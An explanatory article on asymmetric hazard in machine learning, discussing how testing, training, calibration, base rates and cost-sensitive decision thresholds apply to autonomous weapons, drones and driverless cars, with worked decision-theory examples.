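# Asymmetric hazard: machine learning in weapons and vehicles where errors are costly

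## What is asymmetric hazard?

Asymmetric hazard is a situation in which some errors do far more harm than others, or far more harm than a correct action does good. If a film recommender picks the wrong film, the viewer skips it and the company loses a click, but if a targeting system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, someone may die. The two systems may run on the same kind of software and be right equally often, but they differ in how much one wrong output harms people, property or the mission in the setting where each is used.

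The phrase "asymmetric hazard", in this sense, comes from American military testing. In 2018, analysts in that field warned that machine learning had had its great successes where mistakes had minor consequences, and that mistakes in weapons and unmanned vehicles would be more serious.

### Training, autonomy and testing

Machine learning is software that learns from data without explicit programming. In its most common form, engineers collect examples that pair an input *x* with the correct answer *y*: an aerial photograph, say, and the label "truck". They choose a loss function *L*, which puts a number on the mismatch between the model's answer *h(x)* and the right one. Training then adjusts the model to make the average loss over all *m* examples as small as possible:

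$$\text{average loss} = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that *L* usually measures an abstract distance between predicted and true values, not loss of life or of quality of life. Suppose a model labels 1,000 photographs and gets ten wrong, with a loss of 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer. Its average loss is 0.01 whether the ten errors are trucks labelled as vans or buses labelled as missile launchers. Engineers can make *L* penalize some errors more than others, but someone must first know how much harm each kind of error would do. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) observe in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that developers typically judge models for safety-critical work by average performance, although a model with a low average error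 is unsafe if its worst losses are large enough.

Many of these models are neural networks, which Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, describe as producing "hunches" that training is supposed to make accurate. A neural network does not follow a chain of rules that an engineer could check, so nobody can read through the program and find the parts that would cause serious mistakes.

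An autonomous system is a machine that perceives its surroundings, reasons about them and selects an action without a person making each choice. Tate and Sparrow adapt this division from the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop of the American colonel John Boyd. Perception turns sensor data into a model of the world. Reasoning extends that model to things the sensors do not show directly, such as what another vehicle is about to do. Selection identifies possible actions and picks one. Machine learning may supply any of these functions, or none. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, the delegation of a task to a machine, from artificial intelligence, which is one means of carrying out the task.

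Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement over what the term means.

Test and evaluation is the organised process of finding out whether a system does what it should. American defence programmes divide it into developmental and operational testing. During developmental testing, while engineers are still designing the system, testers characterise its behaviour, diagnose faults and certify that it has reached interim goals. In operational testing, they check whether the people who will use the system can carry out their missions with it. Testers also distinguish verification, which compares a system with its specification, from validation, which compares it with the need it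 is supposed to meet. A system can pass verification but fail validation if the specification left out part of that need.

The basic difficulty in testing is the number of situations to cover. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a car tyre, which needs testing on more than dry, straight, smooth asphalt because drivers also meet curves, water, ice, heat and gravel. All the combinations of such conditions make up the state space. Even a tyre has too many to test, but engineers know which conditions matter and understand the physics that connects them, so they can test a few well-chosen combinations and infer the rest. They have no comparable theory for an autonomous system. They do not know in advance which inputs will matter, and the system's performance may change sharply between one tested condition and the next.

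Avoiding serious errors also means showing that something will not happen. A marksman can prove he can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by hitting it. Armies don't try to prove that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian; they rely on screening and training. Tate and Sparrow expect that an autonomous system may well need convincing evidence that it will never do so. Since proof is impossible, they ask for reasonable confidence that catastrophic outcomes, including ones nobody has thought of, are extremely rare.

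### The 2018 paper

The argument about asymmetric hazard appears in Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, a short paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres for the American government. The institute prepared it for a technical meeting between the United States and Britain. Its core is a list of ten challenges, which the authors took from training materials that the Department of Defense was then developing:

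1. Instrumenting machine thinking: seeing inside the software well enough to tell whether perception, reasoning or selection caused a fault.
2. Linking system performance to autonomous behaviours: working out which of the machine's behaviours help or hinder the mission.
3. Comparing AI models to reality: checking that the machine's internal picture of the world holds the right kind of information.
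4. Concepts of operations and training as design features: settling how people will use the system while engineers are still designing it.
5. Human trust: measuring the attitudes of the people who work alongside the machine.
6. Elevated safety concerns and asymmetric hazard.
7. Exploitable vulnerabilities: finding openings for attack that a human operator would have closed.
8. Emergent behaviour: anticipating conduct that arises from complex surroundings and that nobody designed.
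9. Post-fielding changes: predicting what a system will become if it goes on learning in service.
10. Verification and validation of training data: making sure that the examples are representative and carry correct labels.

The sixth entry combines two concerns, one of which is the absence of a human operator. Testers have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for safety, both on the test range and in the field. In an autonomous system, complex software makes many of those routine safety decisions. Haugh and colleagues expect that software to still contain major bugs during developmental testing and into operational testing, when the algorithms and training data may not be final either. They are most concerned about weapons, highly mobile machines and anything else that would be dangerous in the hands of an unreliable operator.

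The other worry is the harm that errors can do. The authors write that the most striking successes of AI, machine learning and autonomous systems had come where errors had minor consequences, and that this would not generally be true of autonomous military systems. Their examples of errors are designating incorrect targets, responding to spurious cyber attacks, misidentifying people or objects, and crashing unmanned vehicles into obstacles. They add that, apart from driverless cars, few active research programmes were working on applications with "highly asymmetric hazard functions". They don't define the phrase. In statistics, a hazard function is the rate at which failures occur over time, but here it seems to mean, more loosely, how harm varies across the possible outcomes.

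This account describes AI as of 2018. Driverless cars, its one exception, now carry paying passengers. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had unveiled a command for military drone operations. Two months later, an internal memo set the deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

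Official thinking about testing has changed less. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook repeats, almost word for word, the 2018 point about routine safety decisions leaving the hands and minds of operators. It also cites a 2022 workshop whose participants ranked safety as the most critical challenge in testing autonomous systems. This shows that testers are still worried, but not that the 2018 account of machine learning is still accurate. How far that account holds today is an open question.

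### Three claims in one

The passage on asymmetric hazard runs together three claims that need different evidence. The first is that machine learning had its great successes where errors had minor consequences. The second is that errors in military work usually have serious consequences. The third, drawn from the first two, is that testing must change. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

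The historical claim matches how other researchers saw the field at the time. Varshney and Alemzadeh had already separated media recommendation, advertising and spam filtering, where a bad output does no immediate severe harm to people, from surgical robots and self-driving cars, where it can injure or kill. They also noticed that the lower-risk applications have far more data. A company that places advertisements can train on billions of examples and measure its average performance over millions or billions of clicks, while a surgical robot meets a vast range of situations after training on a small sample of them. So the pattern may be real even if the lower risk didn't cause it. If abundant data was the main reason for machine learning's success, it could also succeed in a dangerous application once someone had gathered enough examples.

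The claim about military work is a generalisation, and Haugh and colleagues hedge it by saying that errors "will not generally" have minor consequences and that the listed failures are "potentially" very serious. The hedging seems right, because the same unmanned vehicle could hit a rock on an empty range and need only a repair, or hit a soldier and kill them. It also matters what the machine replaces. The Department of Defense acknowledges that accidents involving its systems kill multiple people every year and destroy millions of dollars' worth of equipment, even with highly trained operators. Autonomy shifts much of the responsibility for preventing such accidents from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

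The other two claims are not enough to support the conclusion about testing, because armed forces have long fielded things whose failure would be catastrophic. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) give the example of systems containing energetic materials such as explosives. These enter service after analyses have put the chance of catastrophic failure typically below one in a million or one in ten million, which is far too small for trials to confirm statistically. Brake failure can also kill, yet Sparrow and colleagues class anti-lock brakes among the autonomous capabilities that raise no new testing problem, because the system compares an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold.

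Familiar methods struggle when errors have serious consequences, the state space is too large and irregular to sample, and no operator is ready to catch mistakes. They work considerably better when any one of these conditions is absent. When all three are present, Haugh and colleagues turn to formal proofs about software, instruments that record its internal states, deliberate searches for failure, and monitors that intervene during use. They also expect that successful fielding will often require giving up some mission capability for better worst-case behaviour.

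### Where the asymmetry lies

"Asymmetric" can describe several different imbalances, and the 2018 paper does not separate them.

The simplest asymmetry is between what an error loses and what a success gains. If each correct action gains one unit and each error loses a thousand, a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 gains 999 units and loses 1,000, so it does slightly more harm than good. A recommender whose bad suggestions lose about as much as its good ones gain does more good than harm if it is right just over half the time. A commander therefore can't judge whether a system is worth using from its accuracy alone.

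The two kinds of error can also differ in how much harm they do. A false positive is acting on something that is not there; a false negative is missing something that is. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of pneumonia, where a false alarm inconveniences the patient but a missed case may be fatal, and examines what follows from treating a miss as 99 times as harmful. In targeting, the false positive is often the worse error because it can mean firing on a civilian. But for a system that defends a ship against missiles, a false negative may be worse because it can kill the crew. Responding to a cyber attack that never happened likewise has different consequences from ignoring one that did.

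Even errors of the same kind can do more or less harm depending on the circumstances. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) describes models for predicting when a robot's navigation is about to fail. Weighting each missed failure by its consequences raised the share of severe failures that a simple model caught from 85.1% to 98.5%, and cut the study's score for the total consequences of misses from 1,940 to 313. A further version also took account of the robot's speed, its distance from obstacles and the uncertainty of its sensors. It caught 99.8%, but scored lower on a measure that also counts false alarms. Much of this further gain came from raising more alarms. With false alarms held equal, this version caught 98.6%, against 98.4% with fixed weights.

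The remaining imbalance is between an error in a trial and the same error in the field. A wrong target designation does almost no harm in a simulator, and on a closed range it may only mean repeating a run, but in combat it can kill. This gap is much of the reason for testing, since it lets engineers find dangerous mistakes before they do serious harm. The gap is sometimes narrow, because testers often have to run an autonomous machine before anyone fully understands its risks, when its software is probably at its worst. In 2018 a self-driving Uber on a trial struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. The safety driver in the car did not prevent it.

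Fielding a system can also multiply an error. Human operators differ, so their mistakes differ to some extent, but Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training set are likely to fail in the same way, and possibly at the same time. A flaw that would destroy one vehicle in testing could, if the test team misses it, affect every vehicle of that type.

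## Why does machine learning do best where errors are cheap?

A machine-learning system improves mainly by making errors, because training changes the model little when its answers are already correct. Training therefore requires errors, and whoever runs it must be able to recognise them and tolerate their consequences.

### The learning loop

A model's errors on stored examples harm nobody, even if it mislabels the same photograph of a truck ten thousand times during training. But those examples don't show what will follow from the system's actions, or everything its users will do with it. Developers can learn this only by deploying the system.

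If errors do little harm, a company can release a product early and let its customers find the faults. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives two examples. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not anticipated. Google seems never to have tried its Gemini image generator on historical figures before release. Neither failure had serious consequences, and the developers learned something from each that their own tests had missed. They could then add the failures to their tests and training data, send every user a corrected version, and repeat the process.

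When errors can cause serious harm, developers have to find faults before release, and they can test only for faults that someone has thought of. Operators then use early versions only in easy conditions, so they collect data from clear weather and quiet streets rather than from the storms and crowds where the system is most likely to fail. Repairs also take longer, because a change that fixes one fault may introduce another, and the system has to be tested again. Each round has to finish before the next can begin, so the delays add up.

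Narayanan and Kapoor compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved in a loop in which better software produced better experience, which was then used to improve the software. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while the cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could scale up from one round to the next. Driving is also a harder problem than chess, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from safety.

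In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against what he called "trial without error," the rule that nobody may try something new until they can show it will do no harm. People learn what is dangerous largely by trying things, so a society that forbids risky trials also gives up the safety it would have gained from them. The same reasoning applies to an unmanned vehicle. Keeping a flawed version off the road prevents its crashes but also keeps its developers from learning how to prevent later ones. The argument is much less persuasive if one early error could be disastrous, or if years might pass before anyone noticed it.

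### Averages and rare cases

A model can stay bad at the cases that matter most, even with unlimited training on stored examples. Suppose a vehicle's training set holds a million images, ten of which show a person lying in the road. Missing all ten raises the model's average error by only 0.00001. Improving from 98.0% to 98.1% correct on the ordinary images lowers it by about 0.001, a hundred times as much. Where the two goals conflict, an algorithm that minimises average error will produce a model that is slightly better on ordinary images but misses the person in all ten.

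Counting each missed person as a thousand ordinary errors reverses the result, but the model has only ten images to learn from and may memorise them instead of learning what a person lying down looks like. Weighting can't help with situations that are missing from the data. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) points out that in those situations the model's answer depends entirely on assumptions built into its design. A model's confidence is usually low near the boundary between two answers, but where there are no examples, assumptions alone may have set that boundary, so the model can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

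An average also describes performance over many uses, and some systems are used only a few times. Varshney observes that if doctors will use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients, they should care less about its average error than about its largest.

### Learning by trying

In reinforcement learning, harmful errors are a problem even during training. The system takes actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards, rather than learning from stored examples with correct answers. It generally has to try an unfamiliar action to learn whether that action is any good.

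A simple way to learn by trial and error is to pick the best action found so far most of the time and a random one otherwise. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second and picks 1% of them at random would take 360 random actions an hour. Any of these may steer the car into a wall, whereas a random move in chess may only lose a game. Removing the randomness prevents most of this damage, but the system may then settle on the first tolerable behaviour it finds and never discover a better one.

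Researchers use the term "safe exploration" for the problem of how a system can learn from its actions without taking any that would do unacceptable harm. To rule out harmful actions in advance, a designer needs some of the knowledge that the trials were supposed to provide. Engineers can first train the system to copy human operators, but skilled operators seldom get into serious trouble, so their records contain few examples of recovering from it. Engineers can also allow only actions they already trust and add others slowly, but this may exclude the best action for a long time. A third option is to move the trials into a simulator.

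Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even errors in booking travel or serving customers, though far less consequential than errors in driving, are serious enough to make it hard for AI agents to learn from real experience.

### Type A and Type B

In 2016 Varshney, then at IBM, sorted uses of machine learning into two types. In Type A, predictions support decisions that can profoundly affect people's lives, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. In Type B, predictions are made at large scale and have slight consequences. Examples include choosing how much to compress a video stream, picking the news story at the top of a page, and identifying the speech sound in a recording.

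Varshney defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more knowledge could in principle remove, such as not knowing whether the training data resemble the cases the system will handle. He finds that the uses with the most harm also have the most uncertainty, though he notes that there is no reason in advance to expect this. Varshney and Alemzadeh, who sort uses by field instead of labeling them with letters, report the same tendency.

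This overlap probably exists partly because it is easier to gather data where errors do little harm. A news site can show one headline to half its readers and another to the rest, and count the clicks, because a dull headline harms nobody. A bank can't experiment so freely with loans. It also waits years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have done so. These last two problems have more to do with the difficulty of checking predictions than with the harm errors do.

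In *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (2022), Johnson, a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School, applied the two types to military software. Her scheme includes a drone, mission planning and tactical decisions alongside the civilian uses. She lists training sets that leave out unusual scenarios among the root causes of failure. The two types are convenient but rather coarse labels, because the harm can vary a great deal within one use. A spam filter is a standard Type B system, yet Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that misclassifying some emails does more harm than misclassifying others.

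If the risk of harmful errors slows the adoption of machine learning, dangerous uses should also be slow to adopt its newer methods. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk and insurance risk. Most rely on decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables. They attribute much of the lag to safety, because testers find it hard to anticipate every condition in which a complex model will have to work. Safety is probably not the only reason, since complex models often do little better than simple ones on small tables of records.

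### Evidence from 2026

By late 2026, progress was fastest in work that fits this pattern, at least on the surface. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

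Video game decompilation is a more vivid case. A game's makers write source code, which a compiler turns into instructions for the machine. Decompilation works backwards from the instructions to source code. In the strictest version of this work, the new source code must compile into a file identical to the original, byte for byte. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that AI agents are so good at this because they can check each attempt against the original and keep trying for hours without a person grading their work. One developer used more than 500 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, to rebuild a 2009 *Call of Duty* game. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of its functions now match the original. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, describes a hobbyist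 community closing because AI had made this once "brutally difficult" work too easy. However, TechSpot notes that many of the recent successes finish projects on which volunteers had already spent five or six years.

Errors in a game waste only computing time, but errors in widely used software can let attackers in. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Experts had historically taken years to write such proofs, which are arguments about a program, written so that another program can check every step. If Claude writes a bad proof, the checker rejects it before anyone relies on it.

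Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain that a proof covers only its own model of the software and its own specification, the written statement of what the software should do. A valid proof may therefore still be about the wrong thing. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove. They write for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but they are right about what a proof covers.

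### Cheap errors or easy checks?

In most of these successes, errors do little harm, but a machine can also check quickly and reliably whether the answer is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which laboratories had deliberately targeted and where software can easily verify an answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where answers are harder to verify. The 2018 argument may therefore have misidentified the cause of these successes.

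Separating the two properties gives four combinations:

| | Wrong answers are easy to recognise | Wrong answers are hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors do little harm** | Rebuilding a game's source code. Agents compare their work with the original and match most of it. | Designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. |
| **Errors can do serious harm** | Proving a security property of a software library. Claude succeeded on 123 libraries. | Predicting sepsis in hospital patients. One widely discussed tool missed two-thirds of cases. |

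The sepsis tool came from the American health-software company Epic. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, it seemed highly accurate in the company's own validation. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so the model was partly predicting a diagnosis that someone had already made. In hospitals it missed most cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

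In the table, success is correlated with how easy the output is to check, not with how much harm an error could do. Four examples are too few to settle the question, especially since the sepsis tool was an older kind of system than the language models in the other three. Cases where one property varies and the other stays roughly the same would be more informative.

METR's tasks come close to isolating the effect of easy checking, since a useless test design and a program that doesn't run both waste a little of somebody's time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, nevertheless describes models as weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding. The models failed to design a useful test and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article adds that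 reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. This suggests that machine learning needs more than errors with minor consequences to do well.

Software is not always easy to check either. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that make programs break the unwritten rules for how they should behave. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a banking program might show one customer another's balance without crashing.

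People disagree about how much AI progress slows when work is hard to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks put the time horizon 33 times higher than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times higher than Google's. Weak checking can't explain the whole gap, because real research is messier than a benchmark in many ways. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) responds to the wider argument that AI can be worse at something and still be improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks, because ease of checking is a matter of degree and skills carry over between easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are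 hard to score, so weak checking seems to slow learning but not stop it.

AlphaZero and the driverless car are again the better comparison for judging whether the harm from an error matters. A lost game and a collision are both easy to recognise, but the car could not have millions of collisions to learn from. The harm seems to matter in its own right, even allowing for the greater difficulty of driving. The proof checker avoids this problem by finding errors before the software is used, whereas a collision reveals the error only after the harm is done.

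A little arithmetic shows how the two properties combine. Let *B* be the total harm a developer will accept while the system learns, *c* the harm from each error, and *q* the share of errors that someone correctly recognises. The developer can afford about *B/c* errors, and learns from a share *q* of them:

$$\text{corrections} = \frac{qB}{c}$$

With a budget of 1,000 units of harm, errors that cost one unit each and perfect checking, the developer gets 1,000 corrections. If each error costs 100 units, that falls to ten. It also falls to ten if errors still cost one unit but only one in a hundred comes to light. (The formula leaves out false alarms, which teach the system the wrong lesson, and it treats all corrections as equally useful.)

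This also suggests why progress in the software cases appears to depend entirely on checking. When *c* is close to zero, as it is for an agent rebuilding a game, harm no longer limits the number of trials, so the developer's progress depends on how well and how fast the checks work. For an unmanned vehicle learning on a public road, *c* is large and every trial uses up some of the budget. The 2018 argument is therefore incomplete for software and closer to the truth for machines that have to learn in the physical world.

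### Changing the setting

The same error does less harm in a trial than in the field, so the value of *c* depends on the setting as well as the model. Developers can therefore reduce the harm done by errors during learning without changing the model.

Johnson describes a student thesis that did this for a warship defending itself against a swarm of drones with a laser. In simulation, the ship won 106 of 161 battles when it fired at the nearest drone first, and 100 of 112 when it fired at armed drones first. Because the battles were simulated, the 67 losses used only some computing time. Three kinds of model then learned to predict who would win, and were right between 77% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and the firing rule. They made 29 errors in 207 predictions. In nine of these errors, the model predicted a win but the ship lost, which would be the more dangerous mistake at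 sea.

Simulation can also supply the rare cases that ordinary data lack. For surgical robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest simulating control failures, noisy sensors and wrong commands from novice operators, and measuring how often the software still makes a safe decision. Alemzadeh and other researchers had reviewed 14 years of incident reports held by the American medical regulator to find out which failures matter.

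But a system trained in a simulator learns how the simulator behaves, which may not match the world. If the simulated drones always fly straight at the ship, the model learns to beat drones that fly straight at the ship. Proofs have a similar problem, because the checker can be perfect and the specification wrong. Errors made in simulation do little harm, but someone still has to check the simulation against the world. Narayanan and Kapoor accordingly limit their argument to uses where errors have serious consequences and which "cannot easily be simulated". Waymo, the American driverless-car company, could keep correcting its simulations with data from cars that had a human driver ready to take over. A military developer has less to correct its simulations with, because the enemy will try things the simulation left out, and combat often fails to show which of the machine's judgements were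 wrong.

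## How should the cost of an error change what a system decides?

Even a well-trained model makes mistakes, so its designers have to decide how sure the system must be before it acts. For a yes-or-no decision, they can use a rule from decision theory that requires only a probability and two costs.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a weapon has to decide whether to treat an object as a target. Let *p* be the probability that the object is one, *C_FP* the cost of a false positive and *C_FN* the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the weapon fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_FP*. If it holds fire, it is wrong with probability *p*, and the expected cost is *p* × *C_FN*. Firing is better when

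$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for firing is a probability of one half. If firing on a civilian is a loss of 1,000 units and missing a target is a loss of one, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. At a 99% probability of a valid target, the weapon should therefore hold fire, because firing has an expected loss of 10 units and waiting has an expected loss of 0.99.

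The costs are reversed for a car deciding whether to brake for a possible pedestrian. A false positive is a needless stop, which might cost one unit, and a false negative is a collision, which might cost 1,000. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.001, so the car should brake even when it is 99% likely that nobody is there.

The classic statement of this theory is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Elkan points out that it can be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also warns that people easily make mistakes when writing down costs, and recommends measuring every outcome from the same starting point. A planner who counts a missed target as a loss of one unit and a hit as a gain of one may have counted the same thing twice.

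### Confidence near the threshold

The rule requires the real probability, but a model produces a confidence score. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the objects it scores at 0.9 really are targets. A score that is off by 0.001 makes almost no difference when the threshold is one half, but it matters a lot when the threshold is 0.999. If the model gives a score of 0.999 and the real probability is 0.998, firing has an expected cost of 2 units, twice that of holding fire.

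Calibration is also hard to check for scores near 0.999. If the model is well calibrated, about one of every 1,000 objects it scores at 0.999 won't be a target. If the true probability is 0.998, about two won't be. One or two errors are too few to distinguish these cases, so developers need many more labelled examples than they would to check scores near one half.

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found this problem in software that sorts written requests. They tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options and gives each a probability. Jev gave a probability of 1.00 to 728 of its answers to Portuguese requests, and 724 of those were correct. Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 means at least 0.995, and the result is compatible with good calibration. But it wouldn't be good enough with the error costs of the weapon above, because acting on all 728 answers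 would cost 4,000 units, while acting on none would cost 724.

Instead of using the formula, designers can pick the threshold that gives the lowest cost on past data. This can help when a model ranks cases correctly but its scores are too extreme, as Elkan notes of one simple family of models. But when one error costs far more than the other, the choice depends on very few mistakes. Brom and Weigang tried this method on one model with a cost ratio of 100 to 1. The threshold with the lowest cost on 1,000 requests cost 0.90 units per request on new ones, compared with 0.59 for the threshold from the formula.

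A model's confidence can be least reliable when it is highest. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that reconstruct the shape of a scene from images. They were overconfident wherever the data allowed a comparison, and most overconfident where their confidence was highest. A simple correction removed most of the overconfidence across a whole dataset but was not reliable for individual scenes. Average calibration can also hide overconfident errors. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026) studied software that looks for anomalies in computer logs. Average calibration scores were moderate, but confidence often exceeded 0.9 on wrong answers, which were too rare to change the average much.

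Calibration may also fail when conditions change. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) describes this problem in the detectors that driverless cars use to find nearby objects, where corrections fitted to familiar data stop working in unfamiliar settings. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work on foggy street scenes showed that recalibration can correct a detector's confidence scores while its ability to locate objects still gets worse. Even with well-calibrated scores, a car in fog would therefore have to slow down or accept more misses.

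### Rare targets

The probability that a detector's alarm is real depends on both the detector's accuracy and the base rate, which is how common targets are among the objects it scans. Suppose a drone surveys 100,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. Its detector flags 99% of the targets and 1% of everything else. That produces 99 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are real.

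*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula. If π is the base rate, *s* the share of targets that the detector flags and *q* the share of other objects that it flags, then

$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

The drone's alarms would pass the 0.999 threshold only if *q* fell from one in a hundred to about one in a million, with the other two numbers unchanged. Existing detectors may be far from that. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) looked at software that detects cyber attacks, which are rare among huge numbers of harmless events. Most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, and the rare exception reached one in a thousand.

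The same 9% would be more than enough for the car to brake, since it is about ninety times the braking threshold. Whether a detector is good enough therefore depends on both its error rates and the decision it is used for.

A model's scores also need correcting when the base rate in use differs from the one in training. Engineers often train on equal numbers of targets and other objects, because otherwise the training data would contain too few targets. Elkan proved how to correct the scores afterwards. A score of 0.99 from a balanced training set means odds of 99 to 1. In the field, where there are 999 other objects for each target, the odds become 99 to 999, and the probability is again about 9%. The correction assumes that only the proportions of targets and other objects have changed, not how they look, which is no longer true if an enemy puts out decoys.

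People are also bad at judging how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of women screened have cancer, and the test catches 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease. An operator who has heard that a detector is "99% accurate" may well assume each alarm has a 99% chance of being right.

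### Disputed and changing costs

Even with perfect probabilities, someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is. No measurement could show how many missed targets are as bad as one dead civilian, and commanders, lawyers and the people who live where the weapon is used will disagree. Their disagreement matters because a ratio of 100 to 1 gives a threshold of about 0.99, while a ratio of 10,000 to 1 gives 0.9999, which allows only about a hundredth of the risk of error on each shot.

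The costs also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. Similarly, a warship that would need near certainty to fire on a distant aircraft might need much less to fire on one that could be about to kill its crew. If shooting down an airliner and failing to stop an attack each cost 1,000 units, the threshold for firing is only a 50% chance that the aircraft is attacking.

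*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that users of a calibrated model can change its threshold without retraining it. They still need to know which situation they are in, because a system that misidentifies the situation will use the wrong threshold, however good its detector is.

So far the system has had only two choices. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises traditional methods for giving a model no option to abstain when it is unsure. Suppose the weapon can ask a person who is always right, at a cost of 0.1 units. Firing without asking is then worthwhile only when the probability that firing is correct is above 0.9999, where its expected cost drops below 0.1. Holding fire without asking is worthwhile only when that probability is below 0.1. The weapon should ask the person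 about everything in between, which may include most of the difficult cases. A real person is sometimes wrong or busy, so asking is less worthwhile in practice than in this example.

### Training with costs

Cost-sensitive learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with errors of unequal cost. One approach accounts for the costs during training, by weighting or repeating the examples where mistakes do more harm. The other trains the model normally, then moves the decision threshold to reflect the costs.

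Elkan recommended the second. He worked out how much to reweight the examples to produce any given threshold, but argued that reweighting makes little difference to what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal and unknown*, compared the approaches on one task. Resampling the data, moving the threshold and adjusting the costs all gave models on the same curve of detections against false alarms, so they changed the trade-off between the two without making the model better at telling the classes apart.

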